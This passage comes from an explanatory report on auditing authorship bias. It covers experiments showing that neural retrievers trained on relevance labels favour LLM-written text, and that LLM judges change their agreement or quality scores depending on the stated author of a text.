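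Their second test is weaker. It uses the document's source, human or machine, to predict its perplexity, and then uses the predicted perplexity to explain its score. With only two sources, this amounts to one division:

effect of perplexity = (mean score of rewrites − mean score of originals) / (mean perplexity of rewrites − mean perplexity of originals)

Suppose rewriting raises the score by 0.5 and lowers perplexity by 10. The method then estimates an effect of −0.05 per unit of perplexity. But if rewriting also shortens the texts by 25 words, the same method estimates an effect of −0.02 per word, and length looks just as much like the cause. The method assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, which is the claim in dispute. Even under that assumption, Wang and colleagues found significantly negative effects in only 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset.

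### Tracing the preference to training data

Xion and Nejdl noticed that all the neural retrievers in their reproduction had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant, so they compared retrievers before and after that training. The table shows how often one of them, Contriever, ranked a relevant original or a relevant rewrite first.

| Contriever's training | Abstracts: original first | Abstracts: rewrite first | Wikipedia: original first | Wikipedia: rewrite first |
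|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without relevance labels | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Then on MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Then on originals from the tested collection | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Then on Llama 2's rewrites of those originals | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever favoured human writing before it was trained on MS MARCO. With Wikipedia passages, it favoured whichever version it was trained on, the originals or the machine rewrites. A preference for machine writing is therefore not built into neural retrievers.

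The evidence from the other retrievers is less clear. One variant of AugTriever strongly favoured rewrites of Wikipedia passages before training on MS MARCO and slightly favoured originals afterwards. Training also made some of the retrievers worse. E5 ranked a relevant passage, original or rewritten, first for 53% of Wikipedia queries before training and 25% afterwards. Contriever is a better test because Xion and Nejdl used an established, publicly available version trained on MS MARCO.

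They also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. If a retriever prefers predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually get the higher score. They measured perplexity by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever, and found that the lower-perplexity version scored higher in close to 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance. For Contriever on scientific abstracts, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards. However, that layer may measure perplexity poorly, since training had changed the network beneath it.

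A larger study also suggests that training on relevance labels can lead retrievers to favour machine text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They scored each retriever's top five results from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human), giving more weight to higher ranks. All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine rewrites on every dataset. SimCSE, which had no such training, favoured human text on 13 of the 14. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured rewrites on 13 and had no preference on the other.

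Training sometimes weakened a retriever's preference for machine text, though. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, Contriever strongly preferred rewrites before training (−0.273) and had almost no preference afterwards (−0.004). Training on MS MARCO seems to have weakened some strong preferences in both directions and left mostly small ones for machine text.

Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers favour machine text because they learn to favour the style of passages labelled relevant. In MS MARCO, these passages have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways.

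To test this, Huang and colleagues varied the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages that people had labelled relevant to other queries, the relevant and irrelevant passages came from the same pool, and the average preference for machine text was only −0.023. When the irrelevant passages came from the wider collection, the average was −0.109. The first retriever was also less accurate, so its smaller bias may only mean that it learned less overall. They conclude that relevance training plausibly contributes to the bias but is not its only cause.

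Perplexity may be one of several cues. Its correlation with the five retrievers' scores was between −0.021 and −0.033, so it accounts for at most about 0.1% of their variation. An influence that small would be hard to detect in Xion and Nejdl's paired test.

Results can also depend on who wrote the query. An earlier paper by the same group, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), studied retrievers that match words instead of comparing embeddings. BM25, one of these retrievers, favoured human documents on all eight datasets when people had written the queries. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, the preference shrank on every dataset and reversed on three. On questions from an online forum, the preference fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because these retrievers match words, they favour documents whose word choice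 resembles the query's. An auditor who tests only human queries may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a system in which a language model writes the queries.

### Matching everything except authorship

In an audit of machine authorship, the attribute under test is the generator's habits. The corrections used in the audits described so far don't work here because they are meant to remove the effect of those habits. A double rewrite would make both texts machine-written and cancel the effect. A paraphrase baseline needs a human writer, because a machine paraphrase has the attribute too. Comparing a human paraphrase with a machine one would show whether the classifier reacts to machine writing or just to rewording.

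The auditor also has to decide which differences between human and machine text belong to machine authorship, and match the others separately. *TEXTMACHINA* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) describes a tool for building datasets of human and machine text, and lists seven differences that can identify the machine text. Some resemble the off-target changes in rewrites, while others arise mainly when a model writes a new text.

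| Difference | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The machine texts are much longer | Limit the output length and shorten texts until both groups have similar lengths |
| Topic | People review hotels and the model reviews cars | Give the model titles, summaries or names from the human texts |
| Structure | The model fails to reproduce the layout of a legal document | Inspect a small trial set and revise the instruction |
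| Disclosure | The text contains "As an AI" | Delete known phrases of this kind |
| Encoding | The model encodes emoji differently | Repair the characters with a program |
| Language | The model answers in another language | Discard texts in the wrong language |
| Context | The model returns only the end of a sentence that the human text gives in full | Remove the same opening from the human text |

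One of their examples combines several of these problems. The human text is a short review of a microwave. The generated text opens with an apology for being a language model, then reviews a hotel at length, and ends with a numbered list in Spanish. A classifier could tell such texts apart without learning anything about machine style.

Shortening a document to control for length could ruin a retrieval audit by removing the passage that answers the query. Retrieval audits still need to account for length, because Llama 2's rewrites of Wikipedia passages in Dai and colleagues' study were 13% shorter than the originals. In their 2026 study, Huang and colleagues had the rewrites expanded until they were longer than the originals. Retrievers trained on relevance labels still ranked the rewrites higher, so brevity doesn't explain the direction of the bias.

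Whether to match length depends on whether the auditor wants to measure the direct or the total effect. A publisher that wants to know whether machine-written articles will push its own articles down in search results needs the total effect, so it should keep the machine-written articles in their usual length and format.

### Changing only the named author

An auditor can test the effect of a stated source without rewriting the text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements about the right position to take on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine, producing 4,800 statements in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which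 gave 192,000 assessments.

The prompt named no author in the blind condition. In the other conditions, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false, since language models had written every statement.

Average blind agreement was above 90% for every pairing of evaluator and writer. Agreement was lower when the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China. DeepSeek's agreement fell from the blind condition by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. Attributing statements to an unspecified language model changed each model's average agreement by less than one point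 from the blind condition.

Because the text is identical, differences in wording, length or topic cannot explain the result. But the added phrase can have effects unrelated to China. Three of the four models also agreed slightly less when the author was described only as "a person", so the best comparison for "a person from China" is another nationality, not the blind condition. On that comparison, Germani and Spitale report lower agreement for China than for France or the US over the whole dataset.

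The design can also separate actual authorship from stated authorship. In the blind condition, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with those of other models. When the prompt named the evaluator as the author, Mistral's average agreement fell and o3-mini's rose slightly. The effect of the named author is well controlled, but actual authorship is confounded with content because the models wrote separate statements and sometimes took different positions. On healthcare, for example, Grok 2 supported a single public insurer, while o3-mini supported a mix of public and private provision.

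### Prejudice or a mismatch with the expected view

The cause of the lower scores is harder to establish. In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the stated author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale argue that the models judge a statement against the view they expect from someone of the author's nationality, rather than showing explicit xenophobia.

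A general prejudice against Chinese people would not predict two of the other results. Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of universal healthcare 0.95 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", explaining that the statement didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

An auditor could test the two explanations by adding statements that defend the Chinese government's position. If the models are prejudiced against Chinese authors, naming one should lower agreement with these statements too. If agreement instead depends on whether the view fits the author, naming a Chinese author should raise it or leave it unchanged. The study's own statements are of little use for this test because the four models mostly wrote positions that they all agreed with.

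A reaction to the named author can also be reasonable. Suppose a judge cannot check a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. If one source is right about such claims 90% of the time and another only 60% of the time, the judge should give the same sentence a 90% or 60% probability depending on the source. It might therefore be reasonable for a fake-news detector to use the publisher as evidence. The author's nationality is much weaker evidence about whether a policy is right, and the prompt's only task was to assess agreement with the text. An auditor should decide before the test whether the label carries relevant information, and tell the model whether to use it.

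Authorship labels can also affect how well a model credits its sources when it answers questions from retrieved documents. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, adding these labels changed attribution quality by 3% to 18% across three models. The models could favour documents labelled as human-written, whereas many retrievers favour unlabelled machine text.

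### Stated source in newer models

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on four of Popov's own documents, including a piece on junior chess in Wales. Popov submitted each document under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". The models rated writing quality from 0 to 10 instead of agreement with political views, so this is a related test and not a replication. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in total.

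The average effects were small. Compared with "Sergey", the name "Chen" lowered the score by 0.001 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.050 for Claude and 0.053 for Gemini. Naming a language model as the author, rather than "Sergey" or nobody, lowered the average score by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini but raised it by 0.12 for Claude.

Some individual documents had larger effects than the averages. For Gemini, "Chen" lowered the score of a book extract by 0.35 and raised that of an economics exam answer by 0.24. The published standard error of Gemini's average effect is 0.016, but it reflects only the variation between thousands of repeated scores of the same four documents. If we treat the documents as a sample of all the texts Gemini might grade, the standard error is about 0.12, more than twice the size of the average effect, and repeated scoring cannot make up for the small number of texts.

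Popov therefore ran a second study with 90 texts written by language models. The judges showed some preference for writing from their own model family, and the effects of the labels still varied from text to text.

The label's effect also depended on how the model received it. In the main experiment, the prompt included the filename, and Claude scored the exam answer 3.56 with no named author and 4.25 when the filename named Claude. In a smaller test in which Claude opened the answer as an uploaded file, the scores were 4.77 with no named author and 4.49 with Claude named, so the effect reversed. An auditor should therefore present the label the way the audited system will receive it.
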